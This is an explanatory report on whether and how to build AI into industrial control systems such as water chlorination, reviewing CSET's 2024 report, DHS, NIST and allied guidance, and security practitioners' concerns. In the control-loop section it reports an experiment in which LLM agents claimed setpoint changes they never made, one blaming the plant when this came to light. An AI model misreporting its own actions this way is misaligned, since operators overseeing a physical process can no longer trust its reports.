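# Should AI Be Built into Critical Infrastructure's Industrial Control Systems Now?

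## How industrial control systems work and where AI can enter them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers and operators' screens that runs an industrial process, such as treating drinking water or generating electricity. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) used in offices. Owners of critical infrastructure have used statistical and machine-learning software alongside these systems for many years. They must now also decide whether to adopt large language models (LLMs), which produce text and code, and AI agents, which use an AI model to choose and carry out actions. Operators, equipment vendors, security practitioners and regulators disagree about how much AI to adopt and how quickly. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI should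 only advise people or also be allowed to act on the physical process.

### The control loop

A control loop holds a physical quantity near a chosen value, called the setpoint. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the steps. A sensor measures a property of the process and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, applies the correction, which changes the process and therefore the next reading. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly runs fixed logic to read sensors and drive equipment.

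Chlorine dosing at a water works is a simple example. Water systems need a consistent minimum of free chlorine, called the residual, to inactivate bacteria and viruses, according to Washington State's *Small Water System Chlorination Controls* (2023). At a hypothetical works, the setpoint for the residual is 1.0 milligram per litre (mg/L), 100 litres of water pass each second, and impurities consume 0.5 mg/L of chlorine before the water reaches the sensor. The pump must then add 1.5 mg/L, or 150 milligrams of chlorine a second. If the flow doubles, the PLC doubles the pump's output to 300 milligrams a second. Engineers call this method flow pacing.

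A second calculation, the trim, corrects the error that flow pacing leaves. If the sensor reads 0.9 mg/L, the error is 0.1, and a controller that corrects by half the error raises the dose to 1.55 mg/L. Most plants use a fuller version, PID control, which combines the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Process Instruments (2026), a maker of water-quality sensors, describes a working installation of this kind with a setpoint of 0.5 parts per million (about 0.5 mg/L).

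The trim is slow because the sensor may sit far downstream of the injection point. A controller that keeps correcting while the chlorine travels will overshoot and then undershoot, as the instrument maker Yokogawa describes in *Chemical Injection / Dosing Using US1000*. The International Society of Automation (ISA) advises on its blog waiting at least twice the analyser's sampling time between trim calculations.

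Operators watch all this on a supervisory screen, the human-machine interface, which shows current readings, history and alarms and lets them change setpoints. For pipelines, grids and water networks, the screen is usually part of a larger system that polls distant sites every few seconds or minutes and brings their data into one control centre.

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, separate from the control loop, and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. At the example works, it might cut off the chlorine feed at 3.5 mg/L, whatever the PLC commands. NIST describes such systems as typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a small water works may have only a simpler interlock, a fixed rule that stops the equipment. Engineers traditionally kept the safety system physically separate so that a failure of ordinary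 control could not disable it. Some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device. If the safety system shares a sensor with the AI, a fault in that sensor can make both fail.

### How OT differs from IT

A failure in operational technology (OT) can kill people, pollute a river or wreck equipment, while an office software failure usually means lost time or data. NIST therefore puts human safety first among OT concerns and protection of the process second. Many plants run continuously, so staff cannot simply restart a misbehaving component, and they plan outages days or weeks ahead. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and older devices may lack the memory for encryption or error logging. Late or irregular responses that an office network would tolerate can be unacceptable in a control loop.

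The same conditions make testing difficult. OT must be tested exhaustively before any change, but a plant that rarely stops offers few chances to do so. AI models are hard to test this way because the company that hosts a model in the cloud may change it without notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that plants keep the model version fixed, log it with every decision, and replay a set of recorded faults whenever the model changes.

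### Levels of a plant and kinds of AI

Engineers commonly sort a plant's equipment by the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, including agencies of six allied countries, mapped AI uses onto these levels in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The table adds the equivalent equipment at the water works.

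| Level | Function | At the water works | An AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Readings that serve to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local control | PLC | A small model on the controller that flags anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screen | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the site | Archive of past readings | Forecasts of when equipment needs maintenance |
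| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office and planning systems | LLMs and agents that streamline workflows |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A predictive model forecasts, classifies or flags anomalies. At the water works, it might use temperature and cloudiness to estimate how much chlorine the incoming water will consume, and engineers can check that estimate against the sensor an hour later. Its main weakness is model drift, a loss of accuracy when the plant or its data no longer match what the model was trained on. For example, a model trained on river water may become less accurate when the works switches to a well.

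Generative AI, chiefly LLMs, produces text, code or other content. Its answers are harder to check than those of predictive AI because they can contain anything that language can express. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Some answers are fluent but false. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) noted that infrastructure companies had long used predictive AI, but it found no explicit example of generative AI in OT. Researchers have since put LLMs in control of real equipment, though only at test facilities.

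### Four uses in one loop

In the chlorine loop, AI can (a) help an engineer write PLC code offline, (b) advise the operator, (c) move the setpoint within fixed limits, say 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L, or (d) drive the pump itself. Option (b) is advisory use, in which the AI recommends and a person decides and acts. Options (c) and (d) are closed-loop use, in which the AI's output changes the process without a person approving each action. (Engineers call any feedback loop closed, with or without AI, so the term is narrower here.) A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it takes effect.

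A mistake in AI-written code does no harm while the code is still on an engineer's computer. If the model reverses a sign, so that the pump speeds up as chlorine rises, an engineer may spot the error in review, and a run against a simulated plant or a supervised start-up would expose it. Once in service, the program follows the same logic on every cycle, with no language model running in the plant. A subtler fault, such as not responding when a sensor fails, could pass all these checks and remain in the PLC unnoticed until that happens.

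*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division, in which unpredictable model reasoning is used only to build the control program and fixed logic runs it. In the paper, LLM agents wrote and installed programs for a small sorting station with a conveyor, a camera and a robot arm. The programs worked, but during commissioning the agents showed weaknesses in diagnosing faults and verifying physical behaviour. At a water works, the engineer would have to do that verification.

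Bad advice from the AI affects the water only if an operator acts on it. If the AI recommends a dose of 0.8 mg/L just as a storm muddies the source, an operator who checks the incoming water will ignore the recommendation, but operators may stop checking. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills, and that false alarms distract staff and cause further errors.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested the advice of four LLMs of different sizes on nine tasks from the records of a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Given only the names, units and quality flags on the plant's display, the models avoided the most tempting misjudgement in about 60% of trials. A written account of how the equipment fits together, with lessons from past incidents, raised this to 80%, and to 98% for the largest model. The quality of the advice depended on both the model and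 what the plant's staff had written down. The models seldom looked up lessons that Joo and Kim left for them in the operating journal.

Once the AI moves the setpoint, fixed limits do part of the operator's job. They block a request for 2.0 mg/L, which is outside the range, but allow a move to 0.8 mg/L during the storm, even though that value is wrong for the day. Only a further check, such as a low-chlorine alarm or an operator who notices the trend, would catch that error. The owner therefore has to choose limits narrow enough that the works can tolerate any value within them for as long as an error might go unnoticed.

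Joo and Kim ran this arrangement on the live plant. Each agent received a goal, such as raising the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, and permission to change one setpoint. A separate layer of ordinary software checked every command for its setpoint, its value, the size of the step, the total change so far, and whether a person had recently intervened. The agents brought the plant into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer blocked 25 of their 61 commands: 15 were for a setpoint the agent had no permission to change, 9 exceeded the limit on total change, and 1 took too large a step. So many were blocked partly because the researchers did not tell the agents which setpoint they could change or what its limits were.

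More worryingly, in at least 4 of the 14 runs the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, and when it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant. An operator would have to use the plant's own log to supervise such an agent.

Fixed limits do not test whether a permitted value suits current conditions. Vyas and colleagues propose a validator that tries to. It checks some proposals against rules, such as whether the named equipment exists and whether the plant can move to the requested state. It tests setpoints in a digital twin, a simulation of the plant, and accepts them only if the simulated process stays safe. If a proposal is rejected, the LLM receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. The tutorial reports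 no performance figures. At the water works, such a simulation would catch the mistaken 0.8 only if someone had modelled how a storm affects the water.

When the AI drives the pump itself, no ordinary controller stands between a wrong output and the water, so a command for full speed takes effect at once. The only remaining limits are the pump's own maximum rate and the safety system, which acts only after the chlorine has crossed its threshold. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested direct control on a laboratory rig with two small heaters. GPT-3.5 held the target temperature with an average error about a third larger than that of a PID controller. In one case, a model miscalculated, split the power equally between the heaters and overheated the one that was already hotter. These models are long out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. A separate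 concern, noted in the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), is that an attacker who manipulates an instruction in a physical loop also manipulates how equipment moves.

### The timing problem

A PLC that acts every 100 milliseconds completes 20 cycles while a language model takes two seconds to answer. If the model controls a chlorine dosing pump, the pump holds its last command until the answer arrives. If the flow of water suddenly halves from 200 to 100 litres a second, the pump keeps adding 300 milligrams of chlorine a second, and over two seconds 200 litres of water receive 3.0 mg/L instead of 1.5. Mixing downstream would probably dilute such a small volume. In Vyas and Mercangöz's heater experiment, however, the average decision took 34 seconds. At that speed, 3,400 litres would get the double dose. The heaters also kept running while the model revised a rejected answer,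 so the temperatures moved away from the readings it was using and it often had to revise again.

Robots simulated in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) completed about 88% of their tasks at up to five times the baseline delay, but only 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty times. When an LLM shared a processor with motor control, the motor controller missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory by itself lowered this only to 72%, because long model calculations still blocked the chip.

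The usual remedy is to leave fast control to conventional controllers and give the LLM only slower decisions, such as adjusting a chlorine setpoint. If the analyser takes a sample every minute, the LLM adjusts the setpoint at most once every two minutes, so even a 34-second answer arrives in time. Timing is therefore a serious problem for an LLM that drives the pump directly, but hardly matters for one that adjusts the setpoint. It also matters less for small predictive models, which can run on the controller itself. Timing is tighter in power grids, where protection and primary frequency control work in milliseconds to seconds. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, excludes agents from both and assigns them decisions that take minutes to days. Its criteria for placing an agent also include how irreversible an error would be and how long a person has to react.

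Few of those involved oppose all AI in plants, but they disagree about which of the four uses are acceptable, when, and on what evidence. CISA and its partners would limit AI's ability to control equipment without human approval, while vendors are already building AI into the devices. A plant manager might accept AI-drafted code after a bench test, ask for a year of logged recommendations before letting the same model change the setpoint, and never let it control the pump directly.

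## The 2024 CSET report and US policy before and after it

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Each of the 16 US infrastructure sectors has a federal agency that oversees its risks, such as the Department of Energy (DOE) for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. The order required these agencies to assess how AI could make their sectors more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks.

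The DOE published a summary of its assessment, *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*, in April 2024. According to Crichton and colleagues, it covers many possible uses, including AI-directed and AI-assisted control of energy equipment. It does not specify whether the AI would be a predictive model or generative AI.

In the same month, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The guidelines sort more than 150 uses of AI into ten categories but do not list the individual uses. They divide the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. At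 the water works described earlier, an attacker might use an LLM to write a script that targets the PLC, or might feed false readings to the model that forecasts chlorine demand. The model might also fail through model drift, without any attacker. An owner who adopts no AI avoids the last two risks but still faces attacks that use AI. To reduce the risks, the guidelines offer a four-part strategy based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to a summary on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers.

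### The workshop and its findings

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used these documents to prepare a workshop in June 2024. Participants came from the federal government, think tanks, industry, universities and five sectors: communications, information technology, water, energy and financial services. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the resulting report, was published in October 2024. Microsoft funded both the workshop and the report. Five of the 15 authors worked at CSET. Others listed affiliations with Microsoft, the telecoms company Ericsson, the bank PNC, the security company Andesite, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electric utilities. The report states that the views are the authors' own.

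In their preparatory reading for the 2024 CSET report, the researchers found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). They found some predictive AI in OT, for example to help operators track the state of their infrastructure, but adoption was limited, partly because owners feared causing errors in critical equipment. Critical infrastructure sectors were considering further uses, including real-time control of energy infrastructure with humans in the loop.

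At the workshop, participants repeatedly raised the gap between rich and poor operators. Large banks and utilities can pay for AI and hire people who understand it, but a local water provider serving a few thousand residents may be unable to. Small utilities also lack data because their equipment is often old or custom-built and may produce no usable digital output. Even when two utilities own the same machine, they may have configured it differently, so a model trained at one may not work at the other. Small operators also have less say in the standards they will later have to follow, which may require staff and money they do not have.

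Participants also found it unclear who inside a company is responsible for AI risk. One called it a "hot potato" passed among executives. Some companies had appointed a chief AI officer, but most shared the job among several executives or gave it to an existing one, typically the chief data officer. Crichton and colleagues discuss mainly executives in charge of information, data and technology. For AI that changes a setpoint, the plant manager or control engineer would also need a clear role, because they are responsible for the process.

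Infrastructure regulations are also hard to apply to AI models because they often require a yes or no answer, while a model's output is probabilistic. Suppose a model that warns of low chlorine catches 99% of such events in testing. Over 200 independent events it will miss two on average, and the chance that it misses none is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. The model cannot satisfy a rule that requires a warning every time. A risk-based rule would take into account other safeguards that might catch the missed events. If a separate fixed alarm catches 95% of them, the expected number that go unnoticed falls from 2 to 0.1.

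Crichton and colleagues argue for a "risk-aware culture" in place of a checklist. Plant engineers already do some of this when they rate safety instrumented systems by how likely they are to fail when needed. AI is harder to rate because model drift can lower its performance without any visible fault.

Operators also struggled with overlapping guidance. NIST alone had separate frameworks for AI risk, cybersecurity and privacy. Each listed many practices, with little advice on which to do first. The cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each had a section on protective measures, but the AI framework had none, and ordinary cybersecurity measures do not cover every weakness of an AI model.

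It was also unclear what counts as an AI incident. Cyberattacks have established reporting channels, but a wrong output without an attacker may not fit them. In Joo and Kim's experiment, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. This would be a borderline case because no attack had occurred.

### What CSET recommended

Crichton and colleagues set out recommendations for each group involved.

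| Addressee | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure operators | Make AI part of ordinary risk management; put a named person in charge of it; be cautious with newer AI, particularly in sensitive or mission-critical tasks |
| Sectors | Develop best practices with input from small operators; expand mutual assistance, such as the electricity sector's scheme for sharing cybersecurity staff in an emergency |
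| Government | Harmonise regulations; tailor guidance to each sector; support independent testing; record which AI systems are in use and what type of model they rely on |
| AI developers | Publish information on training data, test results and known weaknesses; make models easier to interpret and explain |
| Everyone | Share information on AI incidents; train staff; consider a central analysis centre for AI safety and security |

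The advice on newer AI matters most for control systems. Crichton and colleagues urge caution mainly because nobody can test a generative model on every input it might receive, and because thorough tests on physical equipment can be prohibitively expensive or impossible. But they do not specify which tasks are acceptable. A utility could read "mission-critical" as excluding any LLM from its control room, or only LLMs that can change a setpoint. They also do not describe a test that would qualify a system for a larger role.

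### How strong the evidence was

The finding on generative AI rests on incomplete records. For water, the researchers' sources contained no current or near-term example of AI in OT or IT. The EPA's documents were out of date and gave little detail, so the researchers turned to academic reviews. Many entries across all the sectors they examined did not make clear whether anyone had deployed the system or what kind of model it used. Some described only experiments, such as an irrigation prototype never tested in the field.

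The lack of an explicit example could mean that plants were not using generative AI, that they were using it without labelling it, or that nobody had reported it. An engineer who drafted PLC code with a chatbot in early 2024 would probably not have appeared in a federal agency's list. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and ask the government to collect better data. The finding is also out of date, because vendors and utilities have since introduced generative AI into plant operations.

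An invited workshop can show which problems worry well-informed people, but not how common those problems are. Crichton and colleagues report no votes or counts, and treat a topic as important when different participants raised it several times. They list no affiliation with a water utility or a small operator, though they conclude that small operators lack a voice. The organisers also framed the discussion around security, which may have drawn attention away from ordinary malfunctions.

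Microsoft's funding also matters somewhat, because the company sells both AI and security services. The advice to be careful with generative AI goes against Microsoft's commercial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. The suggestion that small operators could buy AI security as a service is more in line with that interest.

### The case for faster adoption

There is still a serious argument for that suggestion. Crichton and colleagues write that small providers "can ill afford to be left behind" in AI for cyber defence, because attackers may use AI to work faster and less visibly. Software can read network logs every night for a utility that has no security staff to do it. Some AI systems that scan security logs date back to the 1990s.

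By 2026 the argument had become more urgent. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, notes earlier CISA warnings that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers. In August more than 100 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a "global surge" in AI-powered defence, arguing that defenders had only a narrow window before attacks became more sophisticated (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Many of the signatories sell such tools, but their warning about the threat may still be right.

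This argument is compatible with caution about AI control. A detector that reads network traffic and alerts a person is advisory, and a false alarm takes up staff time. But if an agent that blocks suspicious traffic by itself cuts the connection between the chlorine sensor and the PLC, the trim no longer has a current reading, and the agent has affected the water without changing a setpoint. Owners should therefore ask whether security tools, too, only advise or also act.

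AI may also not be what a small utility needs first. In 2026 attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices were connected to the internet when they should not have been, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. An AI detector might have noticed the intruders, but changing the passwords and disconnecting the devices would have been cheaper. New AI tools can also add risk. Workshop participants warned that even the network map an operator makes to assess an AI product could be valuable to an attacker.

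### From the DHS framework to the AI Action Plan

In November 2024, a month after the CSET report, DHS published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. DHS wrote it with its AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee of company leaders, public officials and civil society groups. The framework sets out voluntary responsibilities for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and the public sector (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). They cover five areas: securing the environment in which AI runs, designing models responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and effects.

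According to *Setting the Standard*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the framework's definition of an AI developer includes any entity that enables access to a model. A vendor that builds another company's model into a chlorine controller could therefore count as a developer, while the water works remains responsible as the operator. This partly addresses the "hot potato" problem by dividing responsibility between organisations, but the workshop was mainly worried about confusion within a single company.

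Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas called the guidance practical and said that industry had been "intensely engaged" in writing it, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. He expected the board's members to follow the framework and persuade others to do the same, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*. The responsibilities were voluntary, so DHS could not use the framework to penalise a company that ignored them.

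President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Operators could still use the voluntary DHS documents, but the sector agencies were no longer under a presidential order to assess AI risks. Their assessments had been one of CSET's main sources. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*.

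The Action Plan encourages infrastructure companies to use AI for cyber defence and recognises that attackers can hack or manipulate the AI itself, according to CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*. MeriTalk reports that the plan also calls for AI systems that are secure by design and can detect shifts in their own performance, which could help plant staff notice model drift.

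Several of the plan's provisions resemble CSET's recommendations on information sharing. The plan directs DHS to issue guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies, according to the Security Industry Association's *What the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan Means for the Security Industry* (2025). It also proposes an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by DHS. CISA is to add AI to its cyber incident response playbooks, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. These measures deal mainly with security, whereas CSET had also wanted a way to share information about failures that involve no attacker, such as a model that repeatedly recommends the wrong chlorine dose.

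### Federal action in 2026

The closest match to CSET's request for tailored guidance came from NIST in April 2026. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile, or specialised version, of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure, which will cover OT and industrial control systems. The profile is meant to reconcile definitions across existing guidance, take account of old equipment and limited resources, and help operators tell suppliers what they need from an AI system. The note also emphasises predictable behaviour, rigorous testing and safe failure. It was only a starting point, and NIST used it to ask operators for examples of AI use and gaps in current guidance.

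Sheh and Stanley's eight examples include AI that acts as well as AI that advises. One is a diagnostic assistant that gives traceable reasons for its recommendations. Others include autonomous robots with separate fail-safe controllers, and agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits. Only one example, a system for monitoring compliance and risk, explicitly keeps a human in the loop. NIST thus appears willing to consider closed-loop use if the safeguards are good enough, whereas CISA and its allied partners put more weight on human approval in the principles they issued in 2025.

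Two other NIST projects affect the same operators. NIST says the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until January 2026, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks. In September the agency released a draft revision of its main OT security guide. The announcement of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) lists new material on water systems, network monitoring and security architecture, but AI is not among the main changes it lists. A utility that wants to use AI in its control system may therefore soon have to combine three NIST documents with the older frameworks. The infrastructure profile could make this easier if it sets out which practices operators should adopt first.

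The White House has concentrated on cyberattacks. In July 2026 it announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI, to avoid duplicating work. In June, Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to set it up, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group provides part of the information sharing that CSET wanted, but again it covers security flaws rather than mistakes by AI inside a plant.

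In November a White House AI task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the 2015 law protecting companies that share information on cyber threats was then close to expiring. CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CSET had counted on CISA to coordinate between sectors and to collect better data on how they use AI. None of the 2026 measures clearly takes up that request for data, so it remains hard to tell how many plants let AI act on the process.

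Help for small operators has also lagged. In September 2026, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security began a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local bodies and infrastructure organisations find and prioritise security weaknesses. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, and they were taking on more of their own defence after federal support for an information-sharing centre changed, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The pilot resembles the shared assistance CSET recommended, but it cannot by itself pay for new controllers or more staff.

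Two years after the CSET workshop, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, was still asking for more funding for under-resourced operators. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, which also include stronger basic security and wider use of AI defences in OT. The paper cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. That figure matters to owners considering closed-loop AI because, if an attack or a fault disabled both the AI and the ordinary controllers, most of the organisations surveyed could not rely on their staff to run the plant by hand for long.

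## The 2025 allied guidance, security practitioners' warnings and EU law

Operators who cannot run a plant by hand for long need to know in advance how any AI in it might fail. Nine government agencies addressed this problem in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

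The contributors were the oil company BP, the network equipment maker Cisco, four security companies (Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. Some of them have a commercial interest in the subject. Nozomi Networks, for example, advertises threat detection and "AI-driven insights" for industrial networks on the web page for its *Zero-Days at AI Speed*.

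The guidance is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use belongs in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

### From purchase to operation

The agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology would meet the need before considering AI. At the example water works, flow pacing and trim already control the chlorine. A model that forecasts chlorine demand would have to improve on them enough to justify the extra hardware, security and upkeep.

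In a fictional example, an owner wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying, the owner sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better overall equipment effectiveness. With these targets, the owner can tell later whether the product has failed.

If the owner chooses AI, CISA and its partners prefer that the plant push data out to the model rather than give the model a standing connection into the control network. An attacker who takes over the model then has no direct route to the PLC. But a model outside the plant also cannot send a setpoint back, so it cannot be used for closed-loop control. An owner who wants AI to change the setpoint must run it inside the control network or open a path inward, and either choice gives up some of this protection.

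Some OT devices with built-in AI need an internet connection. The agencies want contracts to require vendors to disclose the AI features, the software components and where the model runs. Vendors should also warn customers if they discover the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These warnings would help with failures that involve no attacker, which are hard to report, according to CSET's workshop. The operator should control when AI features are on. A large utility can probably negotiate such terms, but a small waterworks may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

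Testing should start on simple test systems, move to realistic ones that include real control hardware, and only then continue in the working plant. Owners should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The water works might return to a fixed setpoint of 1.0 mg/L whenever the model's forecast of chlorine demand is wrong by more than 0.2 mg/L for an hour. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so that investigators can tell its commands from those of operators.

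The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop, but they do not prohibit it. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or defined points at which a person must step in.

The 2025 allied guidance is stricter about LLMs, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. It gives no failure rates, but even the best-performing model in Joo and Kim's later experiment was not always right, which gives some support to this concern.

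"Safety" in the guidance means protection from physical harm. An LLM should therefore not decide whether to cut off the chlorine at 3.5 mg/L. It is less clear whether the advice also covers a setpoint change between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L. On most days such a change affects only cost and taste, but during a storm too little chlorine could leave bacteria alive.

### False alarms

CISA and its partners want operators to know how many false alarms a detector produces for each real fault. The number can be high even for an accurate detector. Suppose a model checks the dosing pump once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 0.1% of checks. A day has 1,440 minutes, so staff receive about 1.4 false alarms a day. If the pump fails once every 100 days and the model catches every failure, staff receive 144 false alarms for each genuine one.

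If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, staff spend 24 hours on false alarms for every fault they find. That may be worthwhile for a fault that could poison customers, but probably not for a worn bearing. Staff may also stop investigating and dismiss the real alarm with the rest.

Checking once an hour would reduce the figure to 2.4 false alarms per fault, but a fault could then go unnoticed for an hour. The works could instead alert staff only after two positive checks in a row. If the errors were independent, this would leave 0.001² × 144,000, or about 0.14 false alarms per fault. In practice a dirty sensor gives the same wrong reading minute after minute, so the improvement would be much smaller. The works could measure the actual improvement by running the detector for several months without letting it alert anyone.

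False alarms matter more if the detector can act. If it only advises, each one takes ten minutes of work, but a detector that stops the pump by itself would interrupt chlorination 1.4 times a day.

### People as a safeguard

The agencies expect people to catch many of the AI's errors. Operators know the plant's circumstances, and taking part in decisions keeps them trained for emergencies. But the agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose their manual skills and miss whatever the AI misses. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

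How well human approval works depends partly on how often the operator has to give it. If the AI adjusts the chlorine setpoint every two minutes, an operator who must approve each change gets 720 requests a day and will probably start approving them out of habit. An operator who approves one dosing plan each morning has time to look at the weather, the incoming water and the previous day's results. For faster decisions, the works has to rely mainly on fixed limits, independent alarms and automatic return to ordinary control.

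A reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the AI. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. At the water works, an operator could test a sample by hand. Experienced staff can do this best, but CyberScoop reports that many power and water utilities are already losing skilled workers to retirement.

The 15% figure that the OT Cyber Coalition cited in November 2026 comes from a survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without centralised control. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that 34% of respondents said they were partially capable and 40% did not know.

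*Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) describes the respondents as industrial security professionals. Some of the 40% may therefore not know that their plants can run by hand. Seven vendors, including Dragos and Fortinet, sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, so alarming results are good for their business.

SANS also asked security executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised their office IT. Everyone who answered expected production to continue, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Plant managers and frontline operators would have to run the process by hand, but the executives said that only 58% of their emergency exercises require them to take part. The comparison with practitioners is weak because the questions differed and SANS did not publish the number of executives.

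The practitioners' survey covered a more serious failure than the loss of an AI. If an AI that only adjusts the chlorine setpoint fails, the works can return to a fixed setpoint while the PLC continues to run the pump, so nobody has to operate valves by hand. This fallback depends on staff maintaining the ordinary controls and testing them regularly. If the works removes those controls and lets AI drive the pump, manual operation may be the only fallback left.

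### What security firms recommend

Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, argues that owners should be able to see what is happening in their control networks before they add AI. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that factories, grids and data centres are already moving AI into the control loop. Some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He believes pressure from boards and investors is shortening tests and reducing scrutiny of new vendors.

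Lee worries that investigators may be unable to tell whether an attack, a malfunction or an operating error caused an accident, because many plants record too little. AI agents' accounts may not make up for the missing records, since agents gave false reports in Joo and Kim's experiment.

He also asks what would happen if an AI product disappeared overnight in a market downturn. Many plants already depend on one supplier. Hinton reports that 58% of respondents in the SANS survey said they would be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. Lee wants owners to document each dependence on AI and remain able to operate without it.

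Lee reports that companies with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. The figures come from a report by Dragos, which sells the kind of monitoring he recommends. Companies that pay for good monitoring probably also have more staff and better backups, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference.

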